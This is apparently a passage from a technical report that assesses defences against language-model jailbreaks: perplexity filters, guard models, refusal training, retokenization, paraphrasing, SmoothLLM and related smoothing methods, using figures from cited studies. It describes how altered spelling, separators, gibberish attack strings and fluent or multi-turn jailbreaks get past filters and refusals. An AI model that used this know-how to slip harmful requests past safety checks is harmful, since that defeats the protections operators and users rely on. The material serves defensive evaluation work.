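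A fluency test works differently. It uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a prompt X with n tokens x₁ to xₙ, the filter calculates

log ppl(X) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. The prompt passes if the result is below a threshold T.

An example with invented probabilities shows how a hyphen affects perplexity. Suppose that "Where can I buy a paper lantern?" has eight tokens, that "lantern" has probability 0.1 and that each of the others has probability 0.2. The perplexity is 5.5. Replacing "lantern" with "lan", "-" and "tern", with probabilities 0.001, 0.01 and 0.5, nearly doubles the perplexity to 10.5. The ordinary words around the break limit the increase. The perplexity of the three new tokens alone is 58.5. For this reason, some filters also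 divide the prompt into short windows and flag it if any window's perplexity exceeds the threshold.

Jain and colleagues tested both versions, with windows of ten tokens, on gibberish strings produced by a search program. At most 1% of the prompts containing such a string passed. They set the threshold at the highest value found among plainly worded harmful requests, so those requests all passed by design. Because the filter detects odd text, it can miss harmful requests that are written fluently.

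The filters also flag some harmless prompts because their text is unusual. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the basic filter flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions across five models, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on which model supplied the probabilities. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter with the average windowed rate flags about 89 harmless prompts for each attack it catches. Jain and colleagues call discarding so many requests untenable and suggest passing flagged prompts to further checks.

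Separators can hide a word from a word list, but they usually make text less probable, so a fluency test is more likely to block the altered prompt than the original. Jain and colleagues didn't test text with separators, and a light change in a long prompt may stay below the threshold. But an operator who adds separators to every prompt should run the fluency test before adding them, or the filter will flag the operator's own changes.

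### Guard models

Guard models are language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The evidence is mixed on whether they understand broken-up words less well than chat models do. There is no obvious reason why they should, since both start from the same kind of training.

Li, Wu and Liu (2026) report the best result for a guard model in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*. They altered the characters of harmful requests and put Llama-Guard-3, Meta's eight-billion-parameter guard, in front of two chat models. The guard flagged about 95% of 40,530 inputs, which is strong evidence against the idea that altered text generally gets past guard models. However, the sample is less varied than its size suggests, because the inputs appear to come mostly from 200 requests in about 200 versions each.

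An attacker also needs only one version to succeed. If every version had an independent 5% chance of passing the guard, nearly every request would get through at least once in 200 tries, since 1 − 0.95^200 is above 99.99%. Far fewer requests led to harm:

| Chat model | Requests with a harmful answer, no guard | With guard | Harmless prompts refused, no guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 10% | 7.2% | 8.0% |
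| Mistral-7B | 35% | 7% | 11.2% | 12.0% |

Either the guard's misses were concentrated on a few requests, or the chat model refused or misunderstood most of what got through. Both could be true. The guard raised over-refusal by less than one percentage point, even though Li and colleagues tested it with harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones.

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, got much worse results. They collected jailbreaks and harmless prompts from nine public sources and made a second version of each with replaced, misplaced and invisible characters. They scored the filters by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks) with recall (the share of jailbreaks that the filter flags):

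F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Filter | Clean prompts | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, tuned on these jailbreaks | 0.974 | 0.687 |
| DeBERTa-v3, tuned on these jailbreaks | 0.963 | 0.684 |
| LightGBM, decision trees using word and letter counts | 0.968 | 0.948 |
| Granite-Guardian-2B, as released | 0.757 | 0.527 |
| WildGuard-7B, as released | 0.709 | 0.628 |

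About 55% of the test prompts were jailbreaks, so a filter that flagged everything would score 0.71. Neither tuned language model reached that score on altered text, and the released guards barely reached it on clean text. PromptGuard, a guard that isn't in the table, scored 0.703 on clean prompts but flagged 95% of the harmless ones. It hardly distinguished jailbreaks from harmless prompts even on clean text, so its fall to 0.085 on altered prompts is little evidence of lost detection.

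The two tuned language models scored similarly on the altered prompts but failed in opposite ways. Gemma's recall dropped from 97% to 56%, so it missed many jailbreaks it had caught in clean text. DeBERTa still caught 86% of jailbreaks, but its precision fell from 97% to 57%. By the reported figures, it flagged more than three quarters of the harmless altered prompts, compared with about 3% of the clean ones. Only Gemma's failure resembles a comprehension gap. DeBERTa's false alarms would mainly block users who make typing errors or disguise private names.

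LightGBM's good result suggests that a filter can classify altered text without understanding it, by learning which fragments and character counts go with jailbreaks. But the paper's main text doesn't make clear whether LightGBM was trained on altered examples. If it was, the comparison with the tuned language models would be unfair. Majhi and colleagues also didn't check whether a chat model could still follow the altered jailbreaks, so some of the ones the filters missed may have been harmless.

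A one-billion-parameter version of Llama-Guard-3 scored zero on both clean and altered prompts from their collection, which seems to contradict the 95% above. Majhi and colleagues attribute this to the kind of prompts in the collection. The guard checks for harmful content, but many of the prompts tell the model to ignore its rules without asking for anything harmful. Li and colleagues used openly harmful requests, which the guard was built to recognise.

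The effect of a change is easier to isolate when the test starts with prompts that the guard gets right. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested five guard models this way, keeping only unsafe examples that all five had flagged. After attacks modified these examples, even WildGuard, the most robust of the five, missed an average of 19.8% of them. The attacks included more than altered spelling, so the figure describes manipulated prompts in general.

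A guard may change its verdict for reasons other than failing to recognise a word. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) left the user's question unchanged and added retrieved documents around it, as many search assistants do. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict in 24% of cases, and 90% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The question was still spelled normally, so part of the instability seen with altered prompts may come from a general sensitivity to surrounding text.

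### Reading correctly and judging wrongly

Few experiments test whether a checker can read a text separately from how it judges that text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for Chinese in *SinoGlyphBench*. They altered characters by writing their visible components separately or by using similar-looking symbols from other scripts. Two people recovered 99% of the altered characters, so the text stayed readable to humans. Twelve recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then labelled the original and altered versions as hostile, abusive, benign or dependent on context.

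Across 176,916 paired evaluations, altering the text raised the rate of missed harmful texts by 6.1 percentage points and the rate of false alarms by 4.7. The models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original text. Yet overall accuracy fell by just 5 points, so many wrong decisions must have become right. In a smaller, balanced part of the test, accuracy on the originals was about 65%. At that level, losing 24.3% of the correct decisions would lower accuracy by about 16 points, so about 11 points of new correct decisions must have offset most of the loss. When only words with no bearing on the label were altered, the models still lost 18.4% of their correct decisions. Much of the change is therefore instability in both directions rather than harmful content escaping detection.

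Wang and colleagues also had each model write out the text as it appeared, then the message it took the text to convey, and then its label. They recorded the first step that went wrong, with ranges that reflect how closely an answer had to match the correct one:

| First error | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Transcribing the visible text | 16.7–33.8% |
| Recovering the original message | 9.6–14.6% |
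| Judging the recovered message | 26.5–38.9% |

The responses in the last row come closest to showing a comprehension gap inside a single model, since the model wrote out the right message and then labelled it wrongly. But models also mislabelled about 35% of the unaltered texts, and human annotators agreed only modestly before they discussed the cases, so ordinary disagreement over labels could account for much of that row. The results show more clearly that models often failed at the earlier steps. A guard that makes those errors has to read the text more accurately before a better safety policy can help.

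### Refusal training and mismatched generalisation

With refusal training, the same model reads the request and decides whether to decline it, so there is no separate filter that could fail to understand the prompt. In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed that a model might still answer an obfuscated request because of what they called mismatched generalisation. Models learn language from enormous collections of text, which include typing errors, codes and badly scanned pages, but they learn to refuse from a much smaller and more uniform set of requests. They may therefore understand forms of text that their refusal training never covered.

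Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, apply the idea to all jailbreaks that disguise a request's wording, including those that split words with punctuation or spaces. These form one of seven families in their classification. Others, such as role play and persuasion, leave the wording readable but change the request's apparent purpose, so a model that understood every broken-up word would still be vulnerable to them.

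If the explanation is right, current models' tendency to refuse should come from safety training rather than general language training, their safety data should contain few altered prompts, and they should still understand altered words. Li and colleagues tested all three predictions on five open models with four to eight billion parameters.

They measured refusal at the very start of the answer. Before choosing its first token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Li and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and subtracted the highest score among those that typically begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure":

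gap = max logit(refusal openings) − max logit(compliant openings).

A positive logit gap means the model leans towards refusing. (This gap is a difference between two scores and is unrelated to the comprehension gap.) The comparison covered three model families, each with a base version and an aligned version, which has also had safety training. Both versions received the same 50 harmful requests in normal spelling.

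| Model | Base: average gap | Base: leaning to refuse | Aligned: average gap | Aligned: leaning to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.6 | 41 of 50 | 13.6 | 49 of 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.8 | 46 of 50 | 15.7 | 49 of 50 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6 | 49 of 50 | 9.0 | 50 of 50 |

A difference of d between two logits makes one token e^d times as probable as the other. The best refusal opening is therefore about five times as probable as the best compliant one when the difference is 1.6, and about 800,000 times as probable when it is 13.6. The best refusal opening is already the more probable one in the base models on most requests, but this may have nothing to do with refusal, because the list of refusal openings includes "I" and "As", which begin many ordinary sentences.

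Li and colleagues conclude that safety training creates the strong signal, and the table supports them. They also take this conclusion as evidence against another explanation, that altered text weakens refusals because general training left the model with poor representations of rare tokens. That doesn't quite follow, because safety training builds on whatever representations the model already has. A refusal learned later could still fail because those representations are poor.

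### Where the refusal signal sits

To locate the signal, Li and colleagues split the logit gap into the amounts that each layer adds or subtracts. In all five models, the push towards refusal came mainly from roughly the last 30% of layers. Most other layers pushed towards compliance, but a few late layers outweighed them. In Qwen-3-4B, only four of 36 layers supplied the refusal signal. The layers' separate amounts add up to between 65% and 87% of the total, because layers also affect one another in ways that addition leaves out.

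They then ran a model on an altered prompt and, at one layer, replaced its hidden state with the one from the normally spelled version. If this restores the refusal signal, the altered spelling was disrupting the signal through that layer's hidden state. In four of the five models, the replacement had the largest effect at a layer before the late ones that produce the signal. In Mistral-7B, it was layer 9, while the refusal layers run from 22 to 31. The late layers may therefore work normally but receive a poor version of the request from earlier layers. This would fit the finding above that models assemble broken-up words in their early layers. The test used only 20 prompts per model, and the estimates have margins of error of 16 to 21 percentage points, so the exact layers are uncertain.

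### The missing training examples

Li and colleagues also searched 30,000 examples from three publicly available safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. They looked for irregular capitals, letters replaced with digits, and words broken up by spaces, and found no prompt in which someone had done any of these deliberately.

They tested how much such a search could miss by running it on prompts they had altered themselves. It found nearly all of those with digits or irregular capitals. With inserted spaces, it found every heavily altered prompt but only 53% of the moderately altered ones and 30% of the lightly altered ones. If the datasets had contained eight lightly spaced prompts, the search would have missed all of them only about 6% of the time (0.7^8), so such prompts must be rare in these datasets, even if they aren't absent. The search didn't cover hyphens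 or other punctuation inside words, so it gives no figure for most of the separators discussed in this report.

The larger uncertainty is whether public datasets resemble the private ones. Li and colleagues could not inspect the data the models' developers had used, and present the public sets as a stand-in. If a developer already trains on altered requests, this search would not have found that.

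The evidence that the models still understood the altered words is the weakest part of the diagnosis. Li and colleagues gave each model 20 broken-up words and asked what each one referred to. The models identified between 30% (Gemma-3-4B) and 60% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of them. Li and colleagues call this substantial comprehension, but even the best model failed on 40% of the words. A full sentence offers more clues than a single word, so the test may understate what the models understand. Still, a model may fail to refuse a request because it didn't understand it, and only examining the answer can distinguish this from mismatched generalisation.

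### What happens after a missed check

Li and colleagues found that altered spelling could turn the first-token signal from refusal to compliance on 80% to 100% of the requests that the five models had leaned towards refusing. Another model then judged the 167 resulting answers:

| Judgement of the answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 18% |
| Partly harmful | 50 | 30% |
| Not harmful | 87 | 52% |

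The last group includes answers that refused after a compliant opening, stayed general or addressed a different question. Some of these models presumably misunderstood the request, while others understood it and declined a few words later, but the table doesn't separate the two. The judging model also received only the first 300 characters of each answer, so it could have missed harmful content that came later or a refusal that followed a cooperative opening.

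The first token is an imperfect guide to whether a model will refuse. Li and colleagues tested how well the size of the logit gap separates requests that a model refuses from those it answers. A randomly chosen refused request had a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one 98% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 66% of the time for Qwen-2.5-7B. If the gap were uninformative, the figure would be 50%.

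Other results suggest that refusals can hold up well against altered text. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested five open models that had only their usual safety training on harmful requests altered with three fixed disguises. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the requests. Two of the disguises were codes that models of this size may be unable to decode, so the low rate may partly reflect a lack of understanding. But even with the vowels removed, which leaves many English words recognisable, the average was only 3.5%. Li and colleagues allowed many altered versions of each request, which helps to explain their higher rates, because a model that refuses a request in one fixed disguise may still answer it in one of 200.

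Test results also differ between models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), disguised requests, which included codes and foreign languages, drew some harmful answers from each of seven models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the attacks that still worked on these newer commercial models relied on how a request was framed, not how it was encoded. Results from models with four to eight billion parameters are therefore a poor guide to how often altered spelling would get past the strongest current systems.

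A harmful prompt that gets past the input filter matters less if the service also checks the answer. Models usually answer in normal spelling even when the prompt is broken up, so an output filter gets clean text. It is a useful addition to an input filter and refusal training, which both have to handle the altered prompt and may fail on it together. However, a guard that works well on prompts may not work as well on answers. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, GPT-oss-20B was the second most robust guard for prompts and the least robust for answers.

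## Random splitting and random edits as a defence against jailbreaks

A model's sensitivity to tokens can weaken its refusals, but it can also make an attack fail. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a search program that adds a string of gibberish to a harmful request and keeps adjusting it until the model stops refusing. The program tests each string only as written and doesn't favour strings that would still work after a small change. The resulting prompts therefore tend to be more fragile than ordinary requests, which aren't tuned in this way.

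In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested how easily random edits disable GCG strings. Vicuna, an open model, answered 98% of harmful requests with these strings attached, and Llama-2 answered 51%. Randomly changing a tenth of the characters in the strings could bring the rate below 1%.

The strings can carry some meaning, though. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, had Vicuna paraphrase 100 prompts that contained GCG strings. In 83 of the paraphrases, the gibberish became a readable instruction, mostly about the tone, format or language of the answer. They also showed people two paraphrases and the model's answer to one of the original prompts. People matched the answer to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of a string's effect may therefore come from meaning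 that remains when the tokens change.

### Retokenization and its side effect

Jain and colleagues tested retokenization against such strings on three models with seven billion parameters. They used BPE-dropout at rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and averaged the results over four runs. The best rate for Vicuna and Guanaco was 0.4. The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests with dropout set to 0.4.

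| Model | Attack string, normal tokens | Attack string, split tokens | No attack string, normal tokens | No attack string, split tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

Splitting helped Vicuna and Guanaco, but both still answered about half of the attacks. It didn't help Falcon, because breaking the attack string can only bring back refusals that the model would have given without it, and Falcon already answered 78% of harmful requests with no attack string.

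The last two columns show that splitting can also make a model answer more harmful requests when there is no attack string. Vicuna's rate rose from 6% with normal tokens to 11% with split tokens. Guanaco's rate hardly changed at a dropout rate of 0.4, but Jain and colleagues report that over the range of dropout rates it ended up at about the same level with and without the attack string. After reading the answers to check that they were coherent, they concluded that the models were poor at refusing once their usual tokenization was disrupted. This fits mismatched generalisation, since refusal training uses canonical tokens almost exclusively.

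At a dropout rate of 0.4, the evidence for the side effect is thin. Guanaco's two points could easily be chance, and Falcon's rate fell by five. But even a small side effect matters, because the operator splits every prompt, and many harmful prompts contain no attack string at all. Suppose that a share *a* of the harmful prompts do contain one. On Vicuna, splitting prevents 27 harmful answers for every hundred of those prompts and causes 5 for every hundred of the others. The two effects cancel out when

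27a = 5(1 − a),

which gives a ≈ 16%. If fewer than about one in six harmful prompts contain a string, Vicuna gives more harmful answers with the defence than without it. For Guanaco, the break-even share is about 4%.

Later results for smaller models look better. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), retokenization lowered the rate of harmful answers, averaged across direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak, by 15 to 28 points in six Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. For direct requests alone, the rate fell by 7 to 19 points in five of the models and rose by 4 points in Qwen-1.8B-Chat, so the side effect is not universal. However, small models also understand split tokens worst, so some of the drop may be due to confusion, which would affect harmless users too.

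Jain and colleagues measured the effect on harmless users with AlpacaEval, using the win rate against a reference model. At a dropout rate of 0.4, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. At 0.8, they show a Vicuna reply that contains an apology and a statement that it isn't sure what the user is asking. A judge that only checks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would count that reply as a refusal, and therefore as a success for the defence.

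They also tried an attack string designed to be less affected by the splitting. It did much worse than the original string against the defended Vicuna (11%, compared with 52%), slightly worse against Guanaco (50%, compared with 52%), and slightly better against Falcon (81%, compared with 78%). This is a weak test of an adaptive attacker, because the search for the string ran with dropout switched off and so never optimised the string against the defence itself.

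To remove the side effect, they suggest fine-tuning with BPE-dropout, so that the model learns to refuse split requests too. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) supports part of this idea. A Llama model with about one billion parameters, fine-tuned with BPE-dropout, was more accurate on language tasks with unusual tokenizations than one fine-tuned on canonical tokens. Refusals may not improve along with accuracy, however. To improve them, the fine-tuning data would presumably have to pair split harmful requests with refusals.

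### Paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues got better results by having another model rewrite the prompt. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, to paraphrase each prompt in at most 100 tokens, and gave the target model only the paraphrase. The rates of harmful answers were:

| Model | Attack string | Attack string, paraphrased | No attack string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
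| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing undid nearly all of the attack's effect. Alpaca answered 95% of harmful requests even without the attack, so removing the attack string made little difference. Its rate fell to 88% with paraphrasing because GPT-3.5-turbo, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes returned a refusal instead of a paraphrase. Part of the protection therefore came from GPT-3.5-turbo's training to refuse harmful requests, which Alpaca largely lacked.

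Paraphrasing also avoids the side effect of retokenization, at least in the Vicuna results, where no previously failed attack succeeded after paraphrasing. The paraphrase is normal text in canonical tokens, which is what refusal training covers.

Paraphrasing also makes answers to harmless prompts less reliable. AlpacaEval results fell by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco. The 100-token limit can cut details from a long request, and GPT-3.5-turbo occasionally answered the prompt instead of rewriting it. Vicuna then received that answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues see paraphrasing as one of the further checks for prompts that a fluency test flags, since a harmless prompt flagged by mistake would then get a somewhat worse answer instead of none. They also showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model can make it pass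 on an attack string unchanged.

### SmoothLLM

A single random edit may miss the part of the string that matters. SmoothLLM, the defence that Robey and colleagues built, makes several edited copies of the prompt and takes a vote:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, randomly alter a share q of the characters.
3. Have the model answer each copy separately.
4. Let a judge program label each answer as a jailbreak or not.
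5. Take the majority label, and return a randomly chosen answer that has it.

The edits come in three kinds. An insertion adds a random character, a swap replaces a character with a random one, and a patch replaces a run of neighbouring characters. At q = 10%, "Where can I buy a paper lantern?" has three edits, for example:

| Kind of edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Insertion | Whe4re can I bmuy a paper lante%rn? |
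| Swap | Whexe can I buy a paqer lantzrn? |
| Patch | Where can I buy a pk7wr lantern? |

If most of the answers are jailbreaks, step 5 returns a jailbreak. A judge that recognised harmful answers could block them instead, but many judges only check for the usual wording of a refusal, so they give a harmful answer the same label as a helpful answer about lanterns. With such a judge, the vote decides between answering and refusing, and it has to let harmless questions through.

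SmoothLLM brought GCG's success rate below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama-2 when it used swaps and more than six copies. Even two copies lowered the rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama-2. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes fluent jailbreaks for another. PAIR's success rate only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

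The model has to answer every copy of the prompt, so ten copies take about ten times as much compute as one. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs roughly 256,000 queries to produce an attack string, while their defence seldom needs more than 20. But an attacker can reuse a string once it has been found, while the operator has to run the extra copies for every prompt, including harmless ones.

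The edits also make the model less accurate. On PIQA, a set of everyday physics questions with two options each, using 20 copies with q at only 5% lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Guessing gives 50%, so accuracy above chance fell by 24% for Llama-2 and 20% for Vicuna.

Robey and colleagues describe a variant that answers the unedited prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak, and they report normal performance with similar protection. Taken literally, this rule would let some attacks through. If the edits break an attack string, the model refuses the edited copies and the vote finds no jailbreak, so the variant would answer the original prompt with the string intact. Either the description is incomplete or the reported protection has another source.

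### The vote in numbers

The benefit of voting depends on α, the probability that one edited copy fails to jailbreak the model. If the copies are independent, the probability that at least half of them fail is

DSP = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

Here DSP stands for defence success probability, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies and α = 0.7, the defence needs at least three to fail:

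| Copies that break the attack | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² | 0.309 |
| 4 | 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 | 0.360 |
| 5 | 0.7⁵ | 0.168 |
| At least 3 | | 0.837 |

Voting over five copies raises the chance of stopping the attack from 0.70 to 0.84, and eleven copies would raise it to 0.92. Voting lowers the chance when α is below one half. If α is 0.4, the chance falls to 0.32 with five copies and 0.25 with eleven.

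The formula also requires a separate α for each prompt, because an average can mislead. Suppose half the attacks always break (α = 1) and the other half break 40% of the time (α = 0.4). The average α is 0.7, but a vote of five copies stops only 66% of the attacks, while a single copy stops 70%.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string is *k-unstable*, which means that the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the string have changed. If the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the string, and the defence swaps M of them, then

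α = Σ C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed over all possible i from k upwards.

Each term is the probability that exactly i of the M swaps fall inside the string. (The full formula adds a small correction for a random character that happens to equal the one it replaces. In the version that Robey and colleagues print, the first factor is C(M, i), which can't be right because the terms would no longer be probabilities that add up to 1.)

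For example, suppose a prompt has 20 characters and its second half is the attack string. The defence swaps four characters, and the attack fails if at least two of them are in the string. There are C(20, 4) = 4,845 ways to place the swaps. In 210 of them no swap lands in the string, and in 1,200 exactly one does. So α = 1 − 1,410/4,845, or about 0.71, close to the value in the table.

### What the guarantee leaves open

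The binomial formula is correct for any α, but the guarantee needs an assumption to supply the number. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested k-instability on Vicuna and Llama-2 and found that it "rarely holds in practice". Attack success doesn't drop to zero at some number of changed characters. It declines gradually, and for GCG strings on Llama-2 with random swaps, it roughly follows

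ASR(k) = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

After six changes, about 4% of the attacks still work. The last term means that, on this curve, 1.3% survive however many characters change.

A looser version of the strict assumption allows an attack with at least k changed characters to still succeed with probability at most ε. This multiplies the calculated α by at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, an α of 0.70 becomes 0.665, and a vote of five succeeds with probability 0.79 instead of 0.84. The operator has to measure ε for each combination of model and attack, so the guarantee covers only attacks like those already tested.

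Neither version accounts for how edits affect the harmful request itself. The definition of k-instability covers only changes to the attack string, whereas SmoothLLM edits the whole prompt because the string's location is unknown. The guarantee therefore depends on the model refusing a harmful request that contains random typing errors. The retokenization results give some reason to doubt that it will, as does the finding by Li, Wu and Liu that altered spelling can weaken a model's refusals. If the edits break the string but also weaken the refusal, the real α is lower than the calculated one, and if it falls below one half, the vote favours the attacker.

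Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, raise a related worry. The edited copies are unlike the model's training text, so its behaviour on them is hard to predict. They give a condition that doesn't depend on the kind of edit. A vote of N copies succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ten copies and a 95% chance of success, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. The paper describes the bound as tight, but the binomial formula reaches 95% at an α of only 0.70 when a tie counts as a refusal. The condition is therefore safe to use but stricter than necessary. The operator also still has to find out what α is.

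### Dropping tokens and rewriting copies

*Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) introduces RA-LLM ("robustly aligned LLM"), which deletes parts of the prompt instead of changing characters. The model first answers the full prompt. If it doesn't refuse, the system makes several copies with randomly chosen tokens removed and counts how many of those the model refuses. If the count exceeds a low threshold t, the system rejects the prompt. Otherwise the user gets the answer to the original prompt, so the deletions can cause a false refusal but can't garble an answer. RA-LLM also adds less computation than SmoothLLM, since the first ten or so tokens of each answer are enough to spot a refusal.

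The threshold can't be zero, because a harmless question may become unanswerable when it loses a word. "Do you like apples?" can turn into "Do you apples?", and the model's apology for not understanding would count as a refusal. In tests on open models, RA-LLM lowered attack success from nearly 100% to around 10% or less for both optimised strings and popular handwritten jailbreaks.

Its mathematical guarantee covers much less than these results. It holds only if the model refuses the plain request, with tokens randomly removed, more often than t + c, where c is the chance that at least one token of the attack string survives the deletion. If two tokens of a 20-token prompt are the attack and six tokens are deleted at random, both attack tokens disappear with probability 6/20 × 5/19, or 7.9%, so c is 92%. With t = 20%, the model would have to refuse more than 112% of the time, so the guarantee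 can't apply to a two-token attack at these settings, let alone to a GCG string of 20 tokens.

Semantic smoothing keeps SmoothLLM's vote but has a language model rewrite each copy. Ji and colleagues use seven kinds of rewriting, including correcting spelling, summarising and translating. A small trained network chooses among them for each prompt. It tends to choose summarising and reformatting for attacks, and light corrections for harmless prompts. The table compares the defences on Vicuna, using attacks prepared against the undefended model. AutoDAN is a program that refines handwritten jailbreaks.

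| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | AlpacaEval win rate, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 20% | 36% | 50% | 72.2% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 58.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2% | 20% | 26% | 84.4% |

Random swaps stopped the gibberish attack completely but were much less effective against the two fluent attacks. They also lowered performance on harmless prompts by 28 points, compared with only 2.5 for semantic smoothing. Each attack figure is based on 50 requests, so the gap between 0% and 2% is a single request. The comparison also favours semantic smoothing a little, because its network was trained on other GCG and PAIR prompts. It wasn't trained on AutoDAN prompts, but semantic smoothing still did better against that attack than the alternatives in the table. When the attacks ran directly against the defended model,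 PAIR succeeded on 34% of the requests and AutoDAN on 42%.

### Tests on newer models

In *PandaGuard* (2025), Shen, Zhao and colleagues tested 49 models with 19 kinds of attack and found that defences typically reduced attack success by a third to a half. SmoothLLM achieved much larger reductions, fiftyfold and hundredfold, against GCG on Llama-2 and Vicuna. The PandaGuard average covers many attacks and several types of defence, and no defence was best on every measure. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave harmful answers to fewer than 3% of attacks even without a defence, so halving that rate would lower it by at most 1.5 percentage points.

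Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested several defences on six newer open models. One was erase-and-check, a filter that deletes parts of a prompt and looks for a harmful request in what remains. They used 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, without adapting them to the defences. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer.

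| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 1.5% | 11% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 32% | 20% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 43% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither SmoothLLM nor semantic smoothing helped consistently, because a fluent jailbreak doesn't depend on an exact string that random edits could break, and a rewrite that preserves a prompt's meaning also preserves an attack that relies on that meaning.

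Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM looks like the same side effect as with retokenization. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random characters leave the request intelligible but disturb the surface features that trigger a refusal, so a model that was already close to answering does so. They calculate a p-value of about 0.03, without correcting for the many comparisons in the study. Erase-and-check, in the last column, is a filter, so it can't make a model answer a prompt it would have refused. DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 11% under erase-and-check must therefore come from chance, the judge or the way they ran the test. Phi-4's 14-point rise under SmoothLLM isn't much larger, which is another reason to treat it with caution.

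The early figures come from models that an attack could defeat almost every time. Four of the six newer models refused all 100 jailbreaks with no defence, so SmoothLLM could not improve their results. But the same four gave harmful answers in 5% to 76% of cases when attackers spread a request over several turns of a conversation, even with a program monitoring it. Pratap and colleagues used no optimised strings, so their results don't overturn the original finding about GCG. Random edits may still break such strings on current models, but an operator can no longer expect the large overall gains of 2023.

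## Learned insertion of punctuation as a defence

Random edits can damage any word in a prompt, and SmoothLLM needs many copies of each prompt because one set of edits may miss the attack. Reš and colleagues built a rewriter, AlcaTRAz, that avoids both problems. It adds punctuation beside words and leaves the words whole. It also rewrites a given prompt the same way every time, so the model answers only once. A search program works out in advance where the punctuation goes.

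### How a rule rewrites a prompt

A rule is a small tree that lists positions in the prompt, called anchors, and pairs each with an operation and some punctuation marks. The operation puts the marks before, after or around a token.

Each anchor is a fraction r of the prompt's length, so one rule fits prompts of any length. In a prompt of n tokens, numbered from zero, the anchor falls on token number

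j = r × n, rounded down.

The program places anchors at least four tokens apart and outside the first and last 5% of the prompt. If a prompt is too short for that, the program spreads them evenly. The budget of 60% extra tokens also applies, although every prompt may get at least one extra token.

Take the question "Where can I buy a paper lantern for the garden party?", which has 12 tokens if each word and the question mark count as one. An invented rule with three anchors would change it like this:

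| Anchor | Token number | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | Semicolon before | ;can |
| 0.5 | 6 | Brackets around | (lantern) |
| 0.9 | 10 | Colon after | party: |

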